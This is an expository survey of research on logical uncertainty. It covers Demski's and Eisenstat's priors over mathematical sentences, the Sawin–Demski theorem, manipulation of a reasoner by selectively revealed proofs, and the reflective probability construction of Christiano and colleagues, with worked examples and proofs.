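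No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because none can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation gives each consistency check a time limit. To estimate P(φ), it draws sentences, throws out any that lead to a contradiction within the limit, and stops when it has kept φ or "not φ". It records which one it kept, raises the limit and starts again. Each contradiction takes only a finite time to find, so undetected contradictions become rarer as the limit rises, and the fraction of runs that end in φ converges to P(φ).

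The estimate can rise or fall as it converges. *Prior over assertions*, an early online discussion of the idea, contrasts this with Solomonoff's prior, where a program approaches the right value from below by adding weight whenever it finds another program with the right output. With theories, the approximating program sometimes has to subtract weight because a theory that supported φ turns out to be inconsistent.

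Demski saw a use for the unfinished estimates. If a general claim has a proof too long to find in the time available, the approximation treats it like any unproved conjecture. Its probability then tends to rise as more instances turn out to be true, which resembles how mathematicians treat conjectures. He added that making this tendency precise would require further assumptions about how the approximation works.

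*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts, presents a later version by Fallenstein, Demski and the series' author. This version draws programs instead of sentences, and each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the main gain is that some infinite lists, such as the axioms of PA, get a positive probability. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version doesn't predict observations as well as Solomonoff's prior does, in a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap at the end.

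### Making general laws learnable

Suppose the reasoner accepts PA, and Q is a new predicate that does not appear in the axioms of PA. The reasoner checks Q(0), Q(1), Q(2) and so on, and finds that Q holds each time. Ideally, the reasoner's probability for "Q holds for every number" would approach 1. Demski acknowledged that it does not do so under his prior.

The reason is the nonstandard numbers. The sentence "Q fails for some number, and every number for which it fails codes a proof of 0 = 1" is consistent with PA, so the process may draw it. For each ordinary number, PA proves that the number does not code such a proof, so in a theory containing this sentence Q holds for every ordinary number. No list of instances can therefore count against the theory, even though the general law is false in it.

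Some made-up weights show the effect. Let the law have a prior probability of 0.10, let theories of the kind just described have 0.05, and let the remaining 0.85 go to theories in which each Q(n) is like the toss of a fair coin. After k successes the probability of the law is

0.10 / (0.15 + 0.85/2ᵏ).

This probability is 0.39 after three successes and 0.66 after ten, and it never exceeds 2/3. If the 0.05 goes to the coin-tossing theories instead, the probability is 0.99 after ten successes and tends to 1.

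In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues set out to construct priors that allow this second kind of learning. They work in higher-order logic, where statements can generalize over properties and functions as well as objects. Their priors obey Gaifman's condition, so the probability of a general law is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances all hold. They add a condition named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, which assigns probability 0 only to impossible statements.

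The strongest version of Cournot's condition requires a positive probability for every sentence that has a model. Demski's prior meets this version, but Gaifman's condition rules this version out, because it requires a prior that is certain of PA to give "PA is inconsistent" probability 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore require a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some interpretation where every false general claim has a counterexample that the language can name.

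They obtain such priors by putting probabilities on interpretations and carrying them over to sentences. A simple way to do this is as follows:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one interpretation of the restricted kind.
2. For the nth sentence on the list, choose one such interpretation in which it is true, and give that interpretation a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.
3. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which φ is true.

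If U is a general law on the list, its probability after k successful instances is P(U) divided by the prior probability that all k hold. Gaifman's condition makes the denominator fall towards P(U) as k grows, and Cournot's condition keeps P(U) above 0, so the probability of the law tends to 1.

In practice people have probabilities for only some sentences. Hutter and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for extending these to the whole language, and recommend the extension closest to the prior in relative entropy.

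If the language has names only for the ordinary natural numbers, Gaifman's condition assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. But no program can approximate these probabilities, even in the limit. Such a prior describes how someone who already knew all of arithmetic could learn laws about the world.

### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

A natural compromise would be a prior that a program can approximate and whose probabilities approach 1 for at least the true Π1 sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. Will Sawin and Demski showed at the July 2013 workshop that such a prior has a drawback. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced their write-up more than a year later.

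Let Pₛ(φ) be the probability that a program gives to φ at stage s of its work. Suppose that three things hold:

- For every sentence φ, the values Pₛ(φ) approach a limit, P(φ).
- P is coherent and certain of the axioms of PA.
- P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.

Then there is a true Π2 sentence to which P gives probability 0. The abstract puts the conclusion slightly more weakly, as "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true Π2 sentences, while MIRI's list of workshops speaks of limits of zero. Under the three conditions above, a short argument from the diagonal lemma gives exactly 0:

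1. Let D be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "for every n above 0 there is a stage s after n at which Pₛ(D) is below 1/n". This is a Π2 sentence, because a computer can run the program to any given stage and check the value.
2. Suppose D is false. Then for some particular n, the value Pₛ(D) is at least 1/n at every stage after n. That is a true Π1 sentence, so P gives it probability 1. It implies "not D", so P(D) = 0. But then Pₛ(D) must eventually fall below 1/n, which contradicts the supposition.
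3. So D is true. The values Pₛ(D) therefore fall below 1/n for every n, and since they have a limit, the limit is 0.

D is short because it only has to describe the program. A reasoner that has reached the limit can't recover from its mistake by conditioning, since no evidence raises a probability of 0.

The theorem does not apply to the priors from 2012, for a different reason in each case. No program can approximate Hutter and colleagues' prior for arithmetic. Demski's prior is approximable, but its probabilities do not approach 1 for every true Π1 sentence. It gives "PA is consistent" a probability below 1, because the process may draw the negation first.

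How serious the theorem is depends on which Π2 sentences it affects. The twin prime conjecture is a Π2 sentence, and it would be a serious problem if a reasoner became certain that it was false when it was true. But the argument produces only a sentence about the reasoner's own probabilities, and gives no reason to think that sentences like the twin prime conjecture are affected. It does show that no computable reasoner can learn all the Π1 truths and keep an open mind about everything else.

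### Nine-tenths of a very long list

The December 2013 workshop turned to the opposite kind of inference, from a statistic to a single case. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a mathematician with a finite memory, who has probabilities only for the sentences in it and has to respect only proofs that fit inside it. The participants wanted four things from this mathematician's prior:

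- A program can compute it, and can quickly approximate the effect of adding an axiom.
- As the memory grows to include the whole language, the prior approaches a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences enter.
- A sentence of length ℓ gets a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), unless logic forces it to be 0.
- Given that 90% of the sentences on a list are true, any particular one gets a probability of about 0.9, unless logic requires something else.

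Hahn judged that Demski's prior has the second and third properties, and that a program could compute it in this finite setting, though probably not quickly. It lacks the last property, as Christiano first noticed.

Suppose the reasoner learns that a predicate Q, which no axiom constrains, holds for exactly 90% of the numbers below 10¹⁰⁰. Demski's process then decides the sentences Q(n) one at a time, drawing Q(n) or its negation with equal probability as long as both are possible. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ draws, half of them negations, it has reached the 10% limit on exceptions, so every remaining Q(n) must be true.

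If the process reached the numbers in a random order, this would cause no problem. A given number n would be among the first fifth with probability 0.2, in which case Q(n) would have probability 0.5. Otherwise Q(n) would be certain, so the average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But the process tends to draw short sentences first, so Q(0) gets a probability near 0.5. So does Q(n) when n is a huge number with a short description, such as the last hundred digits of the whole part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. Under this prior, easily described numbers are likely exceptions to the trend, although their descriptions have nothing to do with Q.

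A reader of the note objected that it conditions wrongly. Take three unrelated sentences a, b and c, and let q be "exactly one of a, b and c is true". If the process settles a, b and c by fair coin tosses, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Learning q rules out five of them and leaves a, b and c each with probability 1/3, as it should. The process in the note seemed instead to impose q at the start and then toss a coin for a, which gives probability 1/2 to a.

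The reply was that q is itself a sentence that the process can draw. Suppose a and q are short and b and c are long, so that the process settles a first, then q, then b, then c. These are the runs in which q comes out true:

| a | q | b | c | Chance of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| false | true | true | false | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| false | true | false | true | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 |

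Together they have a probability of 1/2. Correctly conditioning on q therefore gives probability 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c. If the process settles q only after both a and b, each of the three has probability 1/3, so the objection is correct only for some orders.

For the long list, almost every run in which the statistical claim is true drew that claim, or a statement that implies it, before most of the list. The chance that 10¹⁰⁰ fair coin tosses come out exactly 90% heads is about 1 in 2 to the power of 5.3 × 10⁹⁹. The chance of drawing the claim near the start is far larger, because the claim is short.

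Demski was not convinced that his prior had a problem. Other short sentences also imply the claim, such as "Q holds for exactly the numbers not divisible by 10", and he expected simple patterns like this to carry much more of the probability than theories in which coin tosses settle Q for the easily described numbers and the rest are then forced. The reply to him used a sequence that is 90% true and has no pattern. After the reasoner has seen very many terms, will each new Q(n) get a probability of about 0.9, or will the easily described ones still be closer to 0.5?

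Demski suggested that the prior could approach 0.9 through theories in which Q depends on other unconstrained predicates. If Q(n) means "F(n) or G(n)", and the process tosses a coin for each, Q(n) has a probability of 0.75. A third predicate raises it to 0.875. But he granted that the easily described cases might still be nearer to 0.5. The size of the error is therefore unsettled, though the small example shows that the bias exists.

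Other readers proposed dropping the preference for short sentences, either by drawing uniformly from the finite memory or by giving every consistent assignment of truth values the same weight. A uniform draw removes the preference for simple theories that lets the prior generalise from examples. With equal weights, the answers depend heavily on which sentences are in the memory and do not converge as the memory grows.

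Hahn lists three tentative repairs from the workshop. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent prior that maximises something like entropy, with short sentences counting for more. The second idea, which Hahn considered the most promising for this problem, replaces "90% of the sentences are true" with "a sentence drawn at random, with short ones favoured, is true with probability 90%". The language would then need symbols for the reasoner's own way of weighting sentences. The third uses the fact that a random list that is 90% true compresses to about 0.47 bits per entry. A process that drew whole groups of sentences, or favoured more expressive ones, might therefore produce the right frequencies without further help.

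### Moving a reasoner with selected proofs

Besides instances and statistics, the reasoner has to learn theorems as it proves them. The obvious rule is to condition on each one. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that, under this rule, someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can push the reasoner's beliefs about other sentences up and down without telling it anything false.

The reasoner here has a prior that a program can compute. It can't be fully coherent relative to PA, so the requirement is only propositional coherence. The prior respects "and", "or" and "not" and treats a sentence that begins with "for all" as an unanalysed unit. It also gives every theorem of PA a positive probability. The simplest version of the result, which is mainly Garrabrant's, concerns any sentence φ with a probability strictly between 0 and 1:

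1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "P(ψ given φ) is at most 1/2". Since a program computes P, PA can settle whether this is so.
2. If P(ψ given φ) is at most 1/2, PA proves ψ. If it is above 1/2, PA proves "not ψ", whose probability given φ is then below 1/2. So in either case PA has a theorem, θ, with P(θ given φ) at most 1/2.
3. Since θ is a theorem, so is "φ implies θ". The manipulator, or troll, proves this implication to the reasoner and does not mention that θ is a theorem by itself.
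4. Conditioning on the implication removes the cases in which φ is true and θ false. The odds of φ were P(φ)/P(not φ), and they are now P(φ and θ)/P(not φ), which is at most half as much.

The original proof obtains θ less directly, from the fact that no program can separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes.

Suppose φ has probability 0.5 and θ has probability 0.4 given φ. When the reasoner learns that φ implies θ, the probability of φ falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The updated prior is still computable, so the troll can find another θ and repeat the process. Ten such rounds take the probability of φ from 0.5 to below 0.001. To raise it, the troll does the same to "not φ". The troll can reverse direction at any time, as long as the probability has not reached 0 or 1.

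Demski compares this to the effect of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and people who learn of this surprising consequence may come to doubt the axiom. The troll's consequences are theorems, so they are no reason to doubt φ, but the reasoner doubts φ because it doesn't yet know this.

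Demski had hoped to prevent such manipulation by having the reasoner condition on "θ is provable" instead of θ. He favoured this rule because a reasoner would endorse it in advance as the right way to respond to proofs. The post shows that a troll can manipulate this reasoner too, under somewhat different conditions. The troll can add extra updates to any sequence of updates on theorems so that the probabilities of some sentences swing forever between values near 0 and near 1.

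The method also works on sentences that the reasoner will later prove or refute, and can leave the reasoner badly wrong about them in the meantime. So it can do harm even if swings in the probability of an undecidable sentence are harmless because no proof will ever settle it. Demski's larger worry was that a reasoner could be misled in the same way without a troll, since it chooses which proofs to look for and could look for them in an unlucky order.

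### Eisenstat's prior

A remark in a discussion at MIRI pointed towards a solution. Someone who sees only red balls come out of a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether another person is picking balls at random or choosing red ones. But the reasoner had updated on each theorem without considering how it came to see that theorem. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that takes this into account, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

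Eisenstat makes two changes to Demski's process. First, the process checks new sentences only for propositional consistency with the earlier ones, which a computer can do with truth tables. Second, the reasoner treats the order in which sentences are drawn as the order in which it will learn truths from the world. When the nth theorem arrives, the reasoner conditions on that theorem being the nth sentence drawn, whereas the older rule conditioned only on the theorem being true.

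Because the sentences are drawn in order, conditioning on the first n amounts to fixing them and letting the process continue. The new probability of φ is the chance that φ turns up in the continuation. Let μ(φ) be the chance of drawing φ in a single draw from the grammar. For any choice of theorems that does not refute φ, the next draw may be φ, so the new probability of φ is at least μ(φ). For the same reason, it is at most 1 − μ(not φ) for any choice that does not imply φ.

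A small case shows how Eisenstat's rule weakens the troll's method. Suppose that φ and θ are unrelated, that only these two sentences and their negations remain to be drawn, and that all four are equally likely. The troll reveals "φ implies θ". Ordinary conditioning rules out one of the four equally likely combinations of truth values and lowers the probability of φ from 1/2 to 1/3. Under Eisenstat's rule, the next draw makes φ true with probability 1/4 and false with probability 1/2, since either "not φ" or "not θ" makes it false. The process draws θ with the remaining probability of 1/4, which leaves φ at 1/2. The total probability of φ is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

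With three such implications, each to a different sentence, ordinary conditioning gives 1/9 and Eisenstat's rule gives 15/64, or about 0.23. If the troll could keep finding consequences as easy to draw as φ itself, the probability would still fall towards 0. But the sentences' chances of being drawn add up to 1, so later consequences must be less and less likely to be drawn. Eventually the process is much more likely to draw φ or "not φ" before it reaches them.

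The same fact makes the beliefs converge. For any sentence φ and margin of error, there is a finite set of sentences, including φ, from which the process is so likely to draw that it will almost certainly settle φ before drawing anything outside the set. Revealed theorems can affect φ through this set only by ruling out combinations of truth values for its members. There are finitely many combinations, so the theorems eventually stop ruling out new ones, and after that the probability of φ moves by less than the margin. The limit depends on which sentences are revealed, not on their order. If every theorem of PA is revealed, the limit is coherent relative to PA.

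A program can compute this prior's values to any desired accuracy at every stage, which is not true of Demski's prior. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, published a few days later, calls it "a rather fundamental advance" and looks for a counterpart that draws programs instead of sentences.

The guarantee against manipulation is weaker than the title suggests. A sentence that takes 300 bits to write may have a μ of around 2⁻³⁰⁰, and with a lower bound that small, a troll can still move the sentence's probability a long way before the beliefs settle. The upper bound also prevents the reasoner from becoming confident of every true Π1 sentence. If it sees only theorems of PA, its probability for "PA is consistent" can't rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing the negation, which is why the theorem of Sawin and Demski doesn't apply to this prior.

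The problem of the 90% also remains, in a purer form. When we learn q from the world, Eisenstat's rule fixes q at that point and lets the process continue, which the reader of Hahn's note had called a mistake. If a is much shorter than b and c, the process will probably settle a next by a fair coin toss, so a again gets a probability of about 1/2.

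## Adding a probability symbol that can refer to itself

Eisenstat's prior is computable, so sentences of arithmetic can describe the program that computes it and the program's output. No program can compute the probabilities of a coherent reasoner that is certain of PA, and there may be no arithmetic formula for them either. The draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász therefore adds a new symbol, written Pr here, to the language of a theory T. T can be any consistent theory, such as PA or standard set theory, that can code sentences and express statements about rational numbers. Pr takes the code of a sentence and returns a number. Sentences that contain Pr also have codes, so the enlarged language can express claims about the probabilities of its own sentences.

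P is still the actual assignment of numbers to sentences, now including sentences that contain Pr. P(φ) is a number that we discuss from outside the language, while Pr(⌜φ⌝) is an expression inside it. We want Pr to mean P, but coherence alone does not ensure this. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* points out that a coherent P could assign probability 1 to φ and probability 0 to the sentence "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 1".

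At the November 2012 workshop, Christiano proposed that a fixed-point theorem could supply a P that agrees with its own symbol. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the first version that seemed to work came a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

### Exact agreement is impossible

The strong reflection principle requires the following, for every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b:

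if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P(a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, for example, setting both a and b to 0.7 makes P certain that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is exactly 0.7.

No coherent P that is certain of T can satisfy this principle. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1.

1. Suppose P(G) = 1. With a = b = 1, the principle makes P certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1. That implies "not G", so P(G) = 0, a contradiction.
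2. Suppose P(G) is below 1. Choose a rational b between P(G) and 1. The principle makes P certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) is at most b. That implies G, so P(G) = 1, again a contradiction.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction inside a formal theory, without mentioning an outside function P. The theory has a rule that whatever it proves has probability 1, and its liar sentence λ is equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". Suppose we add the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. If λ had probability 1, then by the axiom "λ has probability 1" would also have probability 1. But that statement is equivalent to the negation of λ, and a sentence and its negation can't both have probability 1. Therefore λ does not have probability 1. This conclusion is equivalent to λ, so the theory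 has proved λ, and by the rule λ has probability 1.

### The outer reflection principle

The draft replaces the closed intervals with open ones. Its outer reflection principle requires, for every φ and all rational a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Here a may be below 0 and b above 1, so the principle also covers sentences with a probability of 0 or 1.

Half of the argument about G still works. If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜G⌝) is below some b less than 1, and therefore to G. So P(G) must be 1. The other half fails because P now assigns probability 1 only to each statement that Pr(⌜G⌝) is above a particular rational number below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99. Even together, these statements don't imply that Pr(⌜G⌝) equals 1. P can therefore also assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 1, as P(G) = 1 requires.

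The same reasoning gives an exact value for milder liar sentences. Let p be a rational number above 0 and at most 1, and let H be a sentence with

H ↔ Pr(⌜H⌝) < p.

If P(H) were below p, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜H⌝) is below p, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above p, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜H⌝) is above p, so P(H) would be 0. Each result contradicts its assumption, so P(H) is exactly p.

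Yudkowsky's example is the statement H, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." P(H) = 0.3, and P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜H⌝) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any smaller positive distance of 0.3. P assigns probability 0.3 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) is below 0.3", since that is equivalent to H, and 0.7 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) is at least 0.3". It cannot assign probability 1 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) is exactly 0.3", because H would then have probability 0. One reader of the post had once short-circuited a NOT gate, an electronic component that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, to see whether it would flip back and forth, but its voltage settled somewhere in between.

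The outer principle goes from the function P to the symbol Pr, and it implies a principle in the other direction. If P assigns positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. If P(φ) were below a, for instance, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) < a", and so probability 0 to "a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b".

Strict inequalities are less reliable in this direction. P assigns probability 1 to the statement Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, although P(G) = 1. So when P assigns probability 1 to a strict inequality about its own probabilities, we can conclude only that the inequality holds with ≤ in place of <. A commenter on the post called this a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where it is unwise to rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

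### Infinitesimal errors

P is coherent, so it comes from a probability distribution over models. With probability 1, a model drawn from this distribution makes Pr(⌜G⌝) less than 1 but greater than 1 − 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n.

No real number has this property, so the model must be nonstandard and contain infinitesimals, such as 1/c, where c is larger than every ordinary number. With probability 1, every Pr(⌜φ⌝) in the drawn model differs from P(φ) by at most an infinitesimal. The real number nearest to Pr(⌜φ⌝), called its standard part, is then exactly P(φ).

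A reader of Yudkowsky's post also sketched a proof that the lottery cannot give a positive probability to any single model:

1. Take any sentence A with a positive probability, and choose a rational p between one third and two thirds of P(A).
2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B equivalent to "A, and Pr(⌜B⌝) < p".
3. If P(B) were below p, P would be certain of the second part of B, so P(B) would equal P(A), which is more than p. If P(B) were above p, P would be certain that the second part is false, so P(B) would be 0. So P(B) = p.
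4. B therefore divides the probability of A into two parts, "A and B" and "A and not B", each with less than two thirds of the total.
5. We can divide each part again in the same way, as often as we like. Any given model is in only one part at each division, so its probability is less than (2/3)ᵏ for every k, and must be 0.

Coherence alone allowed P to be a weighted average of a few complete theories. The outer principle rules that out.

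### Why such a function exists

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single sentence, such as H with p = 0.3. Suppose we guess that its probability is x. We tell the reasoner that Pr(⌜H⌝) lies in every open interval containing x, and ask which probabilities it could then give to H.

| Guess x | What follows about Pr(⌜H⌝) | Possible probabilities of H |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | it is below 0.3 | 1 |
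| exactly 0.3 | it is within any positive distance of 0.3, on either side | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | it is above 0.3 | 0 |

A guess is self-consistent if it is one of the results it can produce, and only 0.3 is. If the symbol's value had to equal the guess exactly, a guess of 0.3 would make H false and could produce only 0, so no guess would be self-consistent.

The full proof makes a guess for every sentence at once. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some guess agrees with itself. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a set some part of the same set, and its conclusion is that at least one point belongs to its own assigned part. It requires the set to be non-empty, convex and compact, each assigned part to be non-empty and convex, and the rule to have a closed graph. These terms are explained as they come up in the proof:

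1. Let 𝒜 be the set of coherent functions on the enlarged language that are certain of T. It is non-empty: T has a model, in which we can give Pr any values we like, and a lottery that always draws this model gives a function in 𝒜.
2. 𝒜 is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If two functions come from two lotteries, we get their average by first choosing a lottery at random, with the same weights, and then drawing a model from it.
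3. 𝒜 is compact. Here this means that any infinite sequence of functions in 𝒜 has a subsequence whose values converge on every sentence, with a limit that is also in 𝒜. To find one, choose a subsequence whose values converge on the first sentence, then a subsequence of that one for the second sentence, and so on. Taking the first function from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on gives a sequence that converges on every sentence. The limit is coherent because each rule of coherence equates sums of finitely many values, and such equations still hold in the limit.
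4. For each P in 𝒜, let R(P) contain every sentence "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" for which P(φ) really is between a and b. Let F(P) be the set of functions in 𝒜 that are certain of everything in R(P). Then P obeys the outer principle exactly when P belongs to F(P).
5. F(P) is non-empty. Any finite selection from R(P) restricts the values of Pr for only finitely many sentences, and we can choose a suitable rational value for each. T does not mention Pr, so it cannot conflict with these choices. A contradiction would need only finitely many sentences, so T and R(P) are consistent together and have a model. A lottery that always draws that model gives a function in F(P).
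6. F(P) is convex, because if two functions are certain of a sentence, so is any weighted average of them.
7. F has a closed graph. This means that if functions Pₙ converge to P, functions Qₙ converge to Q, and each Qₙ belongs to F(Pₙ), then Q belongs to F(P). To check this, suppose that a < P(φ) < b. Since the interval is open, Pₙ(φ) also lies in it once n is large enough. From then on, Qₙ is certain that a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b, so the limit Q is certain of it too.
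8. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to F(P).

With closed intervals, the proof fails at step 7. Let the guesses for H be 0.2, 0.29, 0.299 and so on, approaching 0.3. Each guess gives H a probability of 1, so the limit of the results is also 1. But when the guess is 0.3 itself, a closed interval can require Pr(⌜H⌝) to be exactly 0.3, which gives H a probability of 0.

Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, but this space has one dimension for each sentence. A reader pointed out that the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version proved by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg.

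Another reader noticed that step 5 does not allow T to mention Pr, so if T is PA, its induction axioms do not apply to properties such as "the sentence with code n has a probability above 1/2". The reader suggested allowing axioms that mention Pr as long as T is consistent with R(P) for every P in 𝒜. The extra induction axioms meet this condition because the ordinary numbers satisfy induction for every property, whatever values Pr takes. The reader argued that the corresponding axioms of set theory also meet it if set theory has a standard model, and the person who replied in the discussion agreed.

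### What the proof leaves open

The proof is non-constructive because it relies on Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees that a suitable P exists without giving a way to find one. The axiom of choice is not the reason, since readers of the draft showed that the proof works without it.

There can also be many suitable functions. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(⌜K⌝) > 1/2". If P(K) is 1, P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(⌜K⌝) > 1/2", and therefore to K. If P(K) is 0, P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(⌜K⌝) < 1/2", and therefore probability 0 to K. Both values are consistent with the outer principle, and so is P(K) = 1/2.

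A reader gave an example in which this freedom affects a decision. An agent can take a safe option that pays 5, or a risky one that pays 10 if a sentence J is false and nothing if J is true. J is equivalent to "Pr(⌜J⌝) < 0.1", so P(J) = 0.1 and the risky option is worth 9 on average. But suppose P assigns probability 1 to the agent taking the safe option. To evaluate the risky one, the agent divides the Pr of "J is true and I take the risky option" by the Pr of "I take the risky option". Both numbers may be infinitesimal, and the outer principle does not constrain their ratio, which could be greater than 1/2. If it is, the agent values the risky option at less than 5 and takes the safe one, which makes P's assignment correct. Another participant reported similar problems when applying the theory to decisions.

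### In what sense truth becomes definable

The draft compares its result with two older responses to the liar paradox: Tarski's hierarchy of languages, and theories that leave some sentences without a truth value. In an excerpt that MIRI published, it objects that such theories have no predicate for "undefined", and that they make many useful statements about the language undefined along with the paradoxes. In the draft's system every sentence has a probability, and paradoxical sentences get probabilities between 0 and 1.

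A truth predicate should satisfy Tarski's equivalence, True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, for every sentence φ. Suppose we read "Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2" as "φ is true". The outer principle determines how probable the equivalence is for most sentences, and for the liar sentence the definition of the sentence settles it:

| Sentence φ | P(φ) | Probability of "Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2" | Probability of the equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
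| Fairly likely | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Unlikely | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Certainly false | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Liar: "Pr of this sentence is not above 1/2" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The predicate therefore works perfectly for sentences with probability 0 or 1, and almost perfectly for sentences with probabilities near 0 or 1. This is consistent with Tarski's theorem, which rules out only a predicate that satisfies the equivalence for every sentence, because this predicate does not satisfy it for the liar sentence.

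How closely the predicate matches truth also depends on T. If T is PA, P can give a low probability to a true sentence that PA does not settle. But T does not have to be a theory whose axioms a computer can list. It can consist of every true sentence of arithmetic, in which case P gives 1 to all of these and 0 to all the false ones. "Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2" is then an accurate truth predicate for the original language of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem allows this too, because the predicate belongs to a larger language. Unlike the truth predicates in Tarski's hierarchy, this predicate also applies to sentences of its own larger language, including those that contain the predicate itself.

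The result also doesn't conflict with Mercier and colleagues' proof, using Tarski's theorem, that arithmetic cannot define a probability function whose possible worlds all contain only the ordinary numbers. The draft does not define P in arithmetic, and its models include nonstandard numbers.

### Does the proof bring back a metalanguage?

One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* suspected that the theorem avoided the paradox by implicitly reintroducing a metalanguage, a separate language for talking about the original one. The outer principle compares Pr with the function P, but the draft does not show that any formula of the enlarged language defines P. The reader thought the principle was weak without a requirement that some formula define P, and guessed that a P taking only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy the principle.

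This guess was correct for the theorem as the draft first stated it. That version required the outer principle only for sentences of the original language, so one could choose a complete theory, give its sentences probability 1 and their negations 0, and let Pr stand for those values. According to the reply, the restriction was a misprint, and the proof established the principle for the whole enlarged language. In that language, a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 1/2" must have a probability of exactly 1/2, which rules out a P with only the values 0 and 1.

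This showed that the theorem was not trivial, but not that P was definable. Eisenstat and a co-author later found a definable P, described in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. They replace the new symbol Pr with a formula in the language of T that defines a function P, and show that P obeys the outer principle with this replacement.

The main difficulty is that T may now prove facts about the values the formula defines. These facts could contradict R(P) for some guess P, and F(P) would then be empty. Eisenstat and his co-author prevent this by defining P in two steps:

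1. Search for a proof in T that the values of P do not fit some finite list of intervals, such as "the first sentence has a value between 0.2 and 0.3, and the second between 0.6 and 0.7". If there is such a proof, give P values that do fit the list.
2. If there is no such proof, let P be a function that belongs to its own F(P).

The diagonal lemma allows the definition to refer to itself. If T proved that P does not fit a certain list, the search would find the first such proof, and P would then fit the list in that proof. T could prove this too, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the search finds nothing, T cannot rule out any finite list, and F is never empty. Kakutani's theorem then gives the function that the second step needs.

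An ordinary program can approach the values of this P in the limit, and a machine that could tell whether any given program halts could compute them to any accuracy. Something like this is the best one can hope for, since no program can compute a coherent P for a theory such as PA. But the construction is designed to prevent T from proving much about P, so a reasoner cannot use T to work out in detail how its own probabilities behave. Someone who replied to the post was not worried by this, and suggested that the reasoner could learn about its probabilities by conditioning on observations of them, provided it did not start out certain of anything false about itself.

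This answers the complaint that P was not definable. But the proof that P obeys the outer principle for every sentence still takes place outside the system, and P cannot assign probability 1 to that general statement.

### A set for every property

The workshop participants also hoped to apply the same idea to set theory. Early set theory assumed that for every property there is a set containing exactly the things that have it, a principle called unrestricted comprehension. Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Then R is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Standard set theory avoids the problem by using a property only to select members from an existing set.

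The probabilistic version would require only that the probabilities match. For every property φ there would be a set S such that, for each x,

P(x is in S) = P(φ(x)).

For Russell's set, this gives P(R is in R) = P(R is not in R), so both are 1/2. There is no contradiction, because the principle equates the probabilities of the two sentences without making the sentences equivalent.

In early March 2013, MIRI (2013) listed this set theory among the results of the first workshop. MIRI claimed that the theory was strong enough for ordinary mathematics, unlike similar theories based on fuzzy logic, where membership comes in degrees. Those theories had turned out to be incompatible with mathematical induction. Later that month, MIRI said a paper on the set theory was forthcoming. Yudkowsky was more cautious, writing of "whispers" of unrestricted comprehension and warning that the work "could easily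 not work out at all".

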